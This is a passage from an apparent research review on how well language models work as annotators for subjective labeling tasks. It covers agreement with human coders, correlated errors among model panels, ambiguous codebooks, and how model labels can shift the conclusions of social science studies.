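| Hallucinations (invented content) | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 66% |

Task quality depended on requirements that a rater could check. On the other two rubrics, which Mukherjee and colleagues treat as subjective, the models agreed with one another about as much as people agreed with one another, but much less with people. The models seem to have shared a standard that differed from the human one, and a researcher who measured only the agreement among models would have missed the difference.

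The contrast between objective and subjective rubrics rests on a single objective rubric, hallucination, and raters can check at least some hallucinations against facts. The results also varied by language. In Bengali, models agreed with each other much more than with people, but in Telugu the difference was very small.

Agreement is evidence that a label is valid only if the annotators chose it independently and the text is the most likely reason they agree. Models that learned from similar data may agree because they learned the same idea of what "toxic" means. People's agreement can also mislead. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) points out that showing several annotators the same model's suggestions raises their agreement whether or not the suggestions are right.

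### Scores that use only part of the scale

Two annotators can rank texts in the same order while one uses scores from 1 to 5 and the other only 3 and 4. In the Indian-language data, the standard deviation of the models' scores was 69% to 78% of a single person's. On a second set of answers, which gave health advice, the median model's standard deviation was 45% of a single person's.

However, models' scores aren't always more uniform than people's. In Bojić and colleagues' data, the models' sentiment and political scores varied slightly more than people's. Their sarcasm scores varied less, especially those from Llama 3.1, which had a mean of 4.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, compared with a standard deviation of 1.07 for people. Llama 3.1 must have given nearly every text a 4.

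Bunched scores also make alpha harder to interpret. If almost every score is a 4, the disagreement expected by chance is small, and a few 3s and 5s can lower alpha a lot. People and models both had an alpha of 0.25 on sarcasm, but they may have disagreed by different amounts.

A wider spread of scores doesn't necessarily bring a model closer to people. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained three open models on human labels for the health answers, the models' spread rose from 32% to 108% of the human spread, but their correlation with human scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13. Of the three rubrics in the table, task quality had the narrowest spread and the best agreement with people.

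*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* found a larger effect from including examples in the prompt. With four examples, the models' ratings of summaries moved closer to the human distribution, and GPT-4o mini's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.49 to 0.60.

### Predicting where people will disagree

A model that always gives the same label could still help researchers if it could estimate how many people would choose a different one. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tests this on five datasets with yes-or-no labels, which cover hate speech, preferences between chatbot answers, and positive, negative and ambiguous emotions.

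If a share *p* of annotators apply a label, the variance of their answers is *p*(1 − *p*). It is zero when everyone agrees and highest, at 0.25, when they split evenly. Ni and colleagues used two measures:

- **Variance correlation** is the correlation, across texts, between the variance of people's answers and the variance implied by the model's estimate of *p*. Higher is better.
- **Distributional alignment** is the average absolute difference between *p* and the model's estimate. Despite the name, lower is better.

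The measures can point in opposite directions, as in this invented example with three comments.

| | Comment 1 | Comment 2 | Comment 3 | Variance correlation | Distributional alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who apply the label | 10% | 30% | 50% | – | – |
| Model A's estimate | 90% | 70% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Model B's estimate | 30% | 20% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Model A's estimates show exactly how divisive each comment is, but they put the majority on the wrong side for the first two. Model B's estimates are closer to the real shares but barely show which comments divide people.

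Ni and colleagues compared ordinary chat models, trained on human feedback, with reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. Developers train reasoning models by rewarding answers that a computer can check, such as solutions to math problems. The chat models answered either directly or after writing out their reasoning (chain-of-thought). The study tested 60 settings, which combined these three approaches with five model sizes (8 to 671 billion parameters), prompts with or without examples, and two ways of obtaining the estimate. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested.

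The share of annotators who would apply a label was estimated either by asking the model for the percentage directly or by asking it ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. On texts that strongly divided people, asking for the percentage gave the better estimate in 98% of comparisons. Variation between runs of one model is therefore a poor substitute for variation between people.

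On the same texts, reasoning models beat matching chat models in only 18% of comparisons, and longer reasoning rarely helped. But chain-of-thought improved the chat models' estimates in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. On randomly chosen texts, reasoning models did no worse overall, and their estimates were closer to the human shares in 62% of comparisons.

None of the three approaches did well on the divisive texts. Between a third and a half of the annotators were in the minority on each of these texts, so a fixed guess of 50% would never be wrong by more than 17 percentage points. The average error across model sizes was 19 to 29 points, depending on the dataset and the approach. (The guess has an unfair advantage, since it relies on knowing that the texts are divisive.)

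Ni and colleagues read the output for 40 texts on which reasoning and chat models diverged, to find out why the reasoning models did worse. In 85% of cases, the reasoning model's output was written as if everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the chat model's output discussed people with different backgrounds. Training on problems with one right answer could have this effect, but 40 texts are too few to establish that.

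Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, point to training labels that hide disagreement. If 60% of annotators call a joke offensive, a dataset of majority votes labels it "offensive", the same as a slur that everyone flagged. Lu and colleagues instead rewarded a model for stating a confidence close to the share of annotators who chose the same label as the model. They report less overconfidence on disputed texts and no loss of accuracy. Ni and colleagues' results also suggest that models can learn from individual annotators' labels. Two much smaller models trained on thousands of them predicted disagreement better than the best large model on most of the datasets.

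### When one model estimate is better than one person's label

A uniform estimate can be useful even if it is biased. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. They compared each estimate with at least 50 group members' own judgements of the comment.

The expected squared error of an average of *k* answers is

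bias² + *rV* + (1 − *r*)*V*/*k*

where bias is the average error, *V* is the variance of a single answer, and *r* is the correlation between the errors of different answers, apart from the bias they share. More answers reduce only the last term. With a single answer, the formula simplifies to bias² + variance. A randomly chosen member of the group has no bias as a measure of the group's view, so that person's error comes entirely from the spread of opinion in the group. One model estimate is better than one person's label whenever the model's bias² + variance is smaller than that spread.

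Suppose that 30% of women would call a comment toxic. As an estimate of that share, one woman's answer, counted as 0 or 1, has an expected squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A model whose estimates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, has an expected squared error of 0.2² + 0.05² = 0.0425, about a fifth as large. The table shows the square root of the error, in percentage points, when the answers vary independently.

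| Answers averaged | Women's own labels | Estimates from the same model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8 | 20.6 |
| 5 | 20.5 | 20.1 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 20.1 |
| 50 | 6.5 | 20.0 |

Five women do about as well as the model, and ten do better. Running the model again hardly helps, because the 20-point bias remains.

Amin and colleagues found much the same pattern in real data. One model estimate of women's judgements was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels, and sampling the same model again added little. Combining models from different companies helped a little, but the combinations were often still worse than the best single model.

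The model's advantage is greatest when opinion is divided. If 98% of women would call a comment toxic, a single woman's answer is typically off by only 14 points, so a model with a 20-point bias does worse. The advantage also shrinks for some groups. On a separate set of chatbot conversations, a model's errors grew as the group became more specific and were generally larger for smaller racial groups. People were better than most models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Reasoning sometimes made the estimates worse here too, because the models shifted from estimating a group's opinion to applying a definition of toxicity.

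Amin and colleagues also compared versions of Ministral 3 before and after post-training. Post-training cut the variance of the estimates to about a tenth of its earlier value and generally increased their bias. This is evidence that post-training makes models more uniform without making them more accurate, and it is more direct than the comparisons in the previous section, though it can't isolate the effect of safety training.

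These results are for models that estimate a percentage. In most annotation, the model gives a single label, which can't show that 30% of women would disagree. Such a model can still score better than a single person. In the example above, a model that always answered "not toxic" would be 30 points from the true share, compared with 45.8 for one woman's label. *The Alternative Annotator Test* proposes a test that leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model or that person better matches the remaining annotators. The paper proves that, for tasks with fixed labels, a model that always gives the majority label gets a perfect score. The test therefore rewards a model for leaving out minority views, although the paper also suggests a modified version for subjective tasks.

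### Why nine models don't provide nine votes

Researchers often use a majority vote of several models to cancel out individual mistakes. This works well if the models err on different texts. If they err on the same ones, extra votes add little. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of models and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models count as nine votes if the correlation is 0, but as only one if it is 1.

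*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and 100 people had labeled each pair of sentences. A model's label counted as an error if it differed from the one most people chose. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they differed from the human majority 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

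Choosing models from different companies didn't solve the problem, since the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini, with a correlation of 0.60. Chain-of-thought made the models' errors slightly more alike. Disagreement among the models correlated only weakly with disagreement among people (0.30).

Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. This may be too high, because Kohli draws labels at random from the 100 answers to each item, and so can't capture habits that some annotators share across items. The task also isn't labelling hate speech or emotion, although people often disagree on it.

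Errors overlap more among newer and more accurate models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models choose the better of two chatbot answers. A panel of ten, made up of five small open models with two prompts each, was worth about 3.5 independent votes. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but the three together were worth only 1.4 votes. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, whereas three models with 92% accuracy and independent errors would reach about 98%. On a dataset of safety preferences, the three models' accuracy fell to 71%, and they were again worth 1.4 votes.

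Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, since several good models would all appear wrong on a mislabeled item. Hossain and colleagues checked this for the ten-judge panel by flipping up to 10% of the reference labels at random, and the correlation between errors barely changed. Mislabeled items could matter more for the three newer models, because they make fewer real errors.

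Treating each model's vote as a separate observation can also make a result look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 answer pairs and tested whether the panel of ten significantly preferred one set of answers. For one type of question, the preference was significant in 79% of samples when they counted every vote separately, but in only 52% when they counted each pair of answers once.

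*Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes TikTok's system for labeling videos that may break its rules. The system uses majority votes that combine one model with up to two people. TikTok doesn't replace those people with more models, because a second or third model often repeats the first one's label.

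## When a model and a person disagree, who is right?

A delegate from the Maldives told the United Nations General Assembly that environmental damage threatened "the existence of our tiny country". Suppose a codebook has the label "climate security" for speeches that present climate change as a threat to international security, and a model applies it to this passage but a person does not. As in any such disagreement, the model may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the passage and the codebook may allow both answers. The codebook that Nakamura and colleagues used for such speeches lists threats to a country's existence as a borderline case but leaves open how to label them.

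A study that uses the person's label as its reference counts a false alarm in all three cases.

### Fourteen studies coded again

Nakamura and colleagues therefore used no reference labels and compared annotators with each other. They took tasks from 14 published political science studies, on subjects from negative campaigning to smoking bans, and drew 100 texts at random for each. Thirteen models and three people used the same codebook to decide whether one label applied to each text. The models ranged from Mistral 7B (May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026) and included Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. The three people were the researchers themselves, all doctoral students in political science. They worked separately and didn't discuss difficult texts, so that they had no more guidance than the models.

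If models were worse annotators than people, a model and a person would agree less than two people do. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement, for every model except Mistral 7B, which did worse than the rest.

| Tasks | Among the three people | Between a model and the people |
|---|---|---|
| Seven more reliable tasks | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven less reliable tasks | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

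On the less reliable tasks, all twelve of these models agreed with people at least as much as people agreed with each other. That doesn't mean the models are more accurate. Two people agree less when either makes slips or has personal habits the other doesn't share. A more consistent annotator makes fewer slips, which raises its agreement with people.

Agreement among the human coders was also low on some tasks. Alpha for the three students ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive language in parliament, which is no better than chance. The students had no training for the tasks, no trial round and no discussion afterwards, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more. In the Dutch study of articles about nurses, two researchers with a shared codebook agreed much more with each other than the lead researcher did with either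 model. The results on the 14 tasks therefore show that recent models do about as well as careful people who have only a short codebook.

The team ran several checks on its own labels. For three of the studies, the students disagreed with the original coders no more than with each other. The team had drafted the codebooks with GPT-5.5, one of the models it tested, and a model may apply its own wording more easily. So the team added three tasks with detailed codebooks by other researchers. One was to sort sentences from party manifestos into economic policy, social policy or neither. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each reached an alpha of about 0.44 with the original coders, who reached 0.45 with each other. Weaker models didn't always come this close.

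Crowd workers agreed with the students less than the models did. The team recruited 165 workers and gave each one 20 texts from a single task, half from those the models disagreed on most and half from those they disagreed on least. The workers' average alpha with the students was 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the models on the same texts, and the models agreed with the students more than the workers did in 11 of the 14 tasks. A model can therefore look worse in a study that uses crowd labels as its reference than in one that uses labels from more attentive coders.

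### The same texts divide people and models

The three students disagreed on 395 of the 1,400 texts, and the models also disagreed more on these texts. Two labels drawn at random from the 13 models' answers differed about 24% of the time on them, compared with about 8% on the texts where the students were unanimous. Individual models also changed their own labels more often between runs on the texts that split the students. Over ten runs, the open model GPT-OSS 20B changed its label at least once on 41% of these texts and 11% of the unanimous ones, though some other models rarely changed their labels on either.

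Experts also often disagreed about the texts that the models disagreed about. Five political scientists who specialized in the subjects labeled 20 texts each, from two of the tasks. They agreed with each other 93% of the time on the texts that the models had agreed about, but only 60% of the time on those the models had disagreed about, where chance would give 50%.

Length, rare words, hedging and negation explained little of this. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that it depends on how a particular rule applies to a passage. In one of their divisive texts, a British minister replying in parliament praises a colleague's "distinguished record" of campaigning for a local hospital. An annotator could call that emotive language or ordinary parliamentary courtesy, and the codebook didn't cover courtesies.

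Ambiguity doesn't explain every disagreement, though. The team compared each model's labels with one student's at a time, separating the texts on which the other two students agreed from those on which they didn't. On the more reliable tasks, the models matched the student 89% of the time on average when the other two agreed and 66% when they didn't. On the less reliable tasks, the averages were 81% and 65%. When two students disagree on a yes-or-no label, the third student's label is always the majority one, so the models sided with the majority on about two thirds of the split texts.

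As a rough estimate from these averages, the models contradicted all three students on about 7% of the unanimous texts in the more reliable tasks and 10% in the less reliable ones. Because there were many more unanimous texts than split ones, they account for over a third of the cases in which a model disagreed with the majority. Model error is a more likely explanation when the students were unanimous, although three people can make the same mistake, and the averages include Mistral 7B.

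### What a clearer codebook changed

One of the 14 tasks used advice to American presidents during Cold War crises. Annotators decided whether a text was mainly about an opponent's politics or about military matters. In one short note, an adviser says that the rebels are not all alike and that having American troops there makes it hard to talk to them. Agreement among the students on this task was low, with an alpha of only about 0.27.

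One of the students then rewrote the codebook with fuller definitions, guidance on mixed texts and worked examples, and the students and models labeled the same 100 texts again. Agreement among the students rose to an alpha of 0.64, and several recent models reached alphas of 0.54 to 0.64 with the students. Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B did worse than before, perhaps because the longer instructions were too much for small models.

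The students had seen the texts before, and one of them had written the new rules, so their agreement might have risen anyway. The crowd workers are a better test because the team randomly assigned them to the old or the new codebook. Alpha among the workers was 0.05 with the old codebook and 0.36 with the new one. Their agreement with the students rose only from 60% to 66%, which could be chance. The comparison also covers only one task, with 10 workers using one codebook and 12 using the other.

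Researchers who clarify a codebook often settle a disagreement by deciding which answer counts as correct. One speech in the climate task names climate change, refugees and war together as challenges that need urgent action. Nakamura and colleagues describe this passage as ambiguous under the original study's definition, because the speaker may or may not be linking climate change to war. Their revised codebook gives it as an example of a text that should get the label. Withholding the label would not have been a mistake under the old definition, but it would be under the new one.

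### Equal agreement can hide extra labels

Even if a model agrees with people as much as they agree with each other, it may still apply a label much more often than they do. In this invented example, two people and a model label 1,000 texts.

| Pair | Labels by each | Labels in common | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 200 and 200 | 130 | 86% | 0.56 |
| A person and the model | 200 and 300 | 170 | 84% | 0.57 |

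The model applies the label 50% more often than either person, yet its alpha with each of them is slightly higher than their alpha with each other. The two people's disagreements cancel out in their totals, since each applies 70 labels that the other does not. The model's disagreements with either person mostly raise its total, because it adds 130 labels to that person's and leaves out only 30.

Nakamura and colleagues don't report how often each annotator applied the labels in the paper or its appendices, so their results can't show whether the models over-assigned, under-assigned or did neither. The team could find out just by counting the labels, all of which it already has.

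Ambiguous texts make the count more important. If both answers are defensible, an annotator who applies the label has not made an error. But the students split on 28% of the texts. Suppose that their majority applied the label to half of these, while a model applied it to all of them and matched the majority everywhere else. The model's estimate of prevalence would be 14 percentage points higher, even if every one of its extra labels was defensible. A habit of resolving doubt in one direction can therefore distort a total without producing a single clear mistake. (The team's own proposal is to report a range that allows for both answers on ambiguous texts.)

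### Labels that people miss or get wrong

Reference labels also contain plain errors. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used models to look for them in four factual consistency datasets, which label whether a source supports a given text. GPT-4, PaLM 2 and two small open models, all long since replaced, relabeled 160 examples from each dataset. When their combined answer differed from the original label, two experts judged the example again without seeing either one. In one case, the source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, yet the original label marked the statement "She is the nominee in 2016" as unsupported.

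The last column below divides the error rate by the rate of disagreement.

| Type of text | Models differed from original label | Original label wrong | Share of disagreements in which the original was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| Fact checks | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

The human label was wrong in roughly a quarter to three fifths of the apparent model errors, and in over two thirds of those where the model was more than 95% confident.

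But the method can only correct labels in the models' favor. The experts checked only the disagreements, so any mistake the models shared with the original annotators stayed in the data. The experts were also two of the paper's authors, and they gave the same answer only 76% of the time before discussing their differences. Factual consistency is also less subjective than hatefulness or emotion.

On subjective tasks, a label can be unusual without being wrong. In *Humans Hallucinate Too*, Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) call a label reasonable if someone who would have chosen differently can still accept the reasoning behind it. To find unreasonable labels, they showed a model a list of texts with their dataset labels, then asked it to label one of those texts. The model could copy the label it had seen, so if it gave a different answer, it probably favored that answer strongly.

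Six colleagues then compared the dataset's label with GPT-4's, shown in random order. For tweets labeled with emotions, they preferred GPT-4's replacement in 41 of 56 cases. But when GPT-4 labeled tweets without seeing the dataset's label, as models do in most studies of over-assignment, the raters preferred its answer in only 28 of 60. In this small test, the human label was about as likely to be the better one. The raters were all male students aged 20 to 28, so other people might have chosen differently, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

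Chochlakis and colleagues also found that models rejected combined labels more often than the labels of individual annotators. For example, if one annotator chooses joy, another love and a third optimism, a majority vote leaves the text with no emotion label. A model's answer of "joy" then counts as a false positive, although one of the three annotators chose joy too.

People also miss things they should label. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), 24 linguistics students labeled sentences from TED talks that expressed a feeling, judged a person or assessed a thing. One student gave no label to "And I remember we got really badly lost", even though "badly" is an explicit assessment. In a longer sentence, a speaker described biologists as furious and then stressed that there was absolutely no evidence of life beyond Earth. One student labeled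 only the first part and the other only the second. Omissions like these reduce the number of labels people assign in multi-label tasks, so a model that found both meanings would seem to over-assign.

Imamovic and colleagues attribute such omissions to fatigue, inattention and long sentences, but they didn't test these causes or count how often each occurred. Most of the students were also not native English speakers. The students agreed poorly with each other. The models agreed most with a trained linguist, partly because the team had used the linguist's labels to choose the best prompt.

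### Which people?

When annotators disagree, a model might agree with some groups more than others. If its labels matched one group's standards, its extra labels might look like errors to everyone else. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) tested for this on four English datasets that record the annotators' gender, race or education. The texts were social media comments, Wikipedia discussions and emails, and the labels concerned toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which have all since been replaced, each labeled the texts with three prompts. The study then compared every answer with every individual annotator's.

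Annotators' demographics made little difference to whether the models agreed with them. The estimated probability of agreement was between 0.46 and 0.55 for every group. Which groups the models agreed with more also varied by dataset. They agreed more with white annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but less on one of the toxicity datasets. Within a dataset, the three models generally leaned the same way, which suggests that the differences came from the texts or the pool of annotators.

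Disagreement among the annotators was by far the strongest predictor. When people disagreed about a text, a model was much less likely to match any one of them. Brown and colleagues point out that this is partly arithmetic. If ten people split six to four, no answer can match more than six of them. The political science comparison avoids this problem, because a model that always sided with the majority would have matched the third student on every split text. The real models did so on only about two thirds of them.

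The study suggests that choosing annotators of a different gender, race or education level would not have removed most of the disagreement with these models. But it compared broad groups, such as white and non-white annotators, so it could have missed differences between smaller ones. It also didn't cover political views, which may matter more for a label like "anti-immigrant". And because it measured agreement, it doesn't show whether the models called more texts toxic than a given group did.

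### How to find out whether extra labels are errors

The most direct test is to have experts judge the texts that only the model labeled, without knowing who labeled what. Experts who see only these texts may guess what the study is about, so researchers should mix in texts that only people labeled, texts that both labeled and texts that neither did. The last two groups also reveal mistakes that the model and the people share. At least two experts should judge the texts independently, using the same codebook, and they should be able to answer that either label is defensible.

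If the experts reject most of the labels that only the model applied but uphold most of those that only the human annotators applied, the model's extra labels are mainly errors. If the experts uphold most of the model's extra labels, the human annotators missed them. If the experts often disagree with each other or accept both answers, the codebook doesn't determine the answer. A random sample of 100 texts that only the model labeled would be enough to estimate the share of upheld labels to within about ten percentage points.

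Two studies have done something similar, with opposite results. In the German study of TikTok comments, nearly all of the expert's disagreements with Qwen3.5 were over labels that only the model had applied. In the study of moral values, the expert usually agreed with the models, but the posts had been chosen for their extra labels. Each study used only one expert, so neither can show how many of the disputed texts experts would also have disagreed about among themselves.

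When experts agree only 60% of the time, their judgments are weak evidence of whether the model or the person is right. Researchers could then clarify the codebook and have the model and the people label a new set of texts. If the model no longer applies the label more often than the people do, the unclear codebook probably caused the difference. If it still does, and experts who don't know the source of the labels now agree in rejecting the extra ones, the model is applying the label too readily.

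## Can model labels change the findings of a social science study?

Social scientists usually want to compare groups of texts rather than learn about any single one. They might ask whether one party talks about migration more than another, or whether a school program improved children's writing. Labeling errors often don't cancel out in these comparisons, though researchers hope they will. In the two largest tests, both of which used models that have since been replaced by newer ones, switching from the original labels to a model's changed about a third of the conclusions.

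### How labeling errors reach the result

The formula for a model's prevalence can be written another way:

model prevalence = false alarm rate + true prevalence × (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a model has the same error rates on two groups of texts. When we subtract one group's prevalence from the other's, the false alarm rate at the start drops out:

measured difference = true difference × (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

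With a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 20%, the measured difference is 70% of the true difference. Its direction stays the same unless the two rates add up to more than 100%, which would make the model worse than guessing.

A model can therefore over-assign a label and still miss a real effect. In a hypothetical study, people apply a label to 10% of 300 texts by men and 16% of 300 texts by women, and a model with the error rates above labels the same texts. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups were really alike. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

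| Annotator | Men's texts | Women's texts | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 16% | 6 points | 0.03 |
| Model | 27% | 31.2% | 4.2 points | 0.26 |

The model applies the label more than twice as often as people do, but the difference between men and women is no longer statistically significant with its labels. The ratio between the groups shrinks even more. Women's texts carry the label 60% more often than men's according to the human labels, but only 16% more often according to the model's. A study using the model's labels would need nearly four times as many texts to detect the difference as reliably as one using human labels, though labeling that many with a model is often affordable.

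More texts don't help when the error rates differ between groups. In that case a difference can appear from nothing:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 10% | 10% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 10% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 15% |
| Measured prevalence | 13.5% | 22.5% |

With 500 texts per group, the p-value for this false difference is about 0.0002, and adding more texts makes the difference look more certain. Real models also have uneven error rates like these. Claude Haiku 5.5 over-flagged comments containing "you", so its labels showed more toxicity deeper in comment threads, where human raters found slightly less. A researcher using the model's labels to study how threads develop would have reached the opposite conclusion from one using the human labels.

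A single accuracy score can't show whether a model's labels will change a study's findings. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even a model with 95% accuracy can introduce arbitrarily large bias if its errors are related to the variables of interest. The error is limited when a study simply compares how common a label is in two groups. If the groups are equally large, the measured difference can be wrong by at most twice the overall share of mislabeled texts. With 95% accuracy, that is ten percentage points, which is still more than many of the differences social scientists study.

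A less accurate annotator can distort a study's findings less than a more accurate one. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated 10,000 patient records in which a new drug multiplied the odds of a side effect by 2.7. Three hypothetical annotators then looked for side effects in the records.

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabels 15% of records at random | 85.0% | × 1.9 |
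| Misses 25% of side effects among patients on the drug, 1% among the others | 93.6% | × 1.4 |
| Misses 3% of side effects among patients on the drug, 30% among the others | 93.8% | × 4.2 |

The random errors pulled the estimate toward no effect, but that estimate was still the closest to the truth. The two more accurate annotators made the drug look much safer or much more dangerous than it was.

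### Testing 2,361 hypotheses twice

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such errors change a conclusion. They first reviewed 93 papers on using language models for annotation in social science. Of these, 85 recommended it, at least under some conditions, but more than half of those did not address validation. Only a handful mentioned that labeling errors could lead to false conclusions.

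The paper's own test used 37 annotation tasks from 21 published studies, on topics including political ideology, hate speech, politeness and humor. Eighteen models labeled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. The models ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o, and newer ones have since replaced them all.

The team then divided the texts of each task into two groups, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos, or tweets with and without the word "Trump". They tested whether a label was more common in one group, once with the human labels and once with a model's. This gave 2,361 hypotheses. A model's labels could show an effect where the human labels showed none, show no effect where the human labels showed one, or show an effect in the opposite direction.

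| Labels from | Invented, where people found no effect | Missed, where people found one | Reversed, where people found one | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the three rates, so hypotheses with and without an effect count equally. It was about 31% for the strongest models and about 50% for the smallest, which did barely better than random labels. For all 18 models, the rate of missed effects was higher than the rate of false ones. Even when GPT-4o's labels gave a significant effect in the right direction, its size was off by 40% on average and was within 10% of the human estimate in fewer than 3% of these cases.

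Random labels produced a false effect only 8% of the time because their errors were unrelated to the groups. The 26% for GPT-4o suggests that its error rates often differed between groups. This is supported by the finding that, for several models and tasks, the model's labels led to more wrong conclusions than labels with the same accuracy score but purely random errors.

Some of these wrong conclusions are less serious than they sound. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's give 0.06, the evidence has barely changed, but this counts as a missed effect. When the human labels fell just short of significance, the model labels showed a significant effect up to 70% of the time. But errors were also common far from that threshold. About half of the hypotheses came from groupings the team made itself, such as whether a text contained a keyword, which may exaggerate the problem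 if the keyword affects a model's labels.

The results are less informative about subjective texts than the list of tasks suggests. When several people had labeled a text and disagreed, Baumann and colleagues removed it so that they could treat the remaining labels as correct. This filtering also weakens their finding that agreement among annotators didn't predict the risk of a wrong conclusion. Most of the tasks for which they could measure agreement had perfect agreement afterward, which leaves little variation to compare.

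### Accuracy, prompts and deliberate manipulation

More accurate models led to fewer wrong conclusions on average, but even highly accurate labels could lead to wrong ones. In one essay-based task, some labels with an accuracy score (weighted F1) of 0.93 still had a 50% risk of producing a wrong conclusion.

Baumann and colleagues also estimated which factors predicted a wrong conclusion. The most important was whether the human labels showed an effect, followed by the task. Prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the variance that their statistical model explained, and the model explained only 15% of the total. Prompts could still matter, because the analysis considered only whether a prompt contained examples and how detailed it was. It also held accuracy constant, and a better prompt would help mainly by improving accuracy.

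Changing the prompt and the model together could produce almost any result. For 94% of the hypotheses without an effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. For 98% of those with an effect, at least one combination hid it, and for 68% at least one reversed it. Part of this is expected from running so many tests. Five prompts and 18 models make 90 combinations, and 90 independent tests with a 5% error rate would give at least one false positive 99% of the time. Even with only the seven best models, the team could invent or hide an effect for about 70% of hypotheses. A dishonest researcher could report only the convenient combination, and readers would have no way to tell.

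### What a few human labels can do

The team also tested 21 remedies that use some human labels. These differed in how researchers chose the texts for people to label, which model labeled the rest, and how they combined the two sets of labels.

When the researchers used 100 human labels and discarded the model's labels, the rate of invented effects was around 10%. When they mixed human labels with uncorrected model labels, it was 30% to 38%. Statistical corrections for the model's errors could also protect against invented effects, and one held the rate near the intended 5% with 100 human labels. But the corrections increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture.

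The rate for 100 human labels is low partly because small samples seldom produce significant results. In the invented study of men's and women's texts, researchers would have about a one-in-seven chance of detecting the six-point difference with 100 human labels, and about a four-in-five chance with 1,000.

Using 1,000 human labels alone reduced the overall risk to about 20%, which was lower on average than with any remedy that used model labels. Picking the model that did best on the human-labeled texts lowered the risk by only about four percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

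Two features of the design favored the human labels, though. The study treated them as correct, so a sample of them could be off by chance but not biased. And no collection had more than 10,000 texts, so 1,000 human labels could cover a large part of it. In a collection of a million texts, model labels could reveal small differences that 1,000 human labels would miss, as long as the model's error rates were similar in the groups being compared.

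### Re-estimating published results

Baumann and colleagues mostly tested their own hypotheses. In *Data Annotation with Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu instead had 15 models relabel the data from 14 published political science studies, then reran the original analyses. They report that the estimates varied greatly and often changed the studies' conclusions. An online summary of the paper, *Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025) — LLM Annotation Evaluation*, puts the share of changed conclusions at 37%. A companion note, *LLM Choice Changes Research Conclusions 37% of the Time*, defines a change as a difference in sign or statistical significance.

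The 37% measures disagreement with the published results, some of which may themselves be wrong. The original labels came from people in some studies and from older trained classifiers in others. According to the summary, Krippendorff's alpha between the models and these labels was only 0.12 to 0.41, but the doctoral students in the study by Nakamura and colleagues often agreed no better than that with each other. A second team of human coders might also have changed some of the conclusions. Neither the 37% nor Baumann and colleagues' 31% has a comparable figure for human coders.

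The estimates also varied from model to model, with a standard deviation 1.9 times their mean. If estimates for a typical study followed a bell curve with that spread, about 30% of them would have the opposite sign from the average. Some studies could therefore have supported or contradicted a theory depending on which model the researchers chose.

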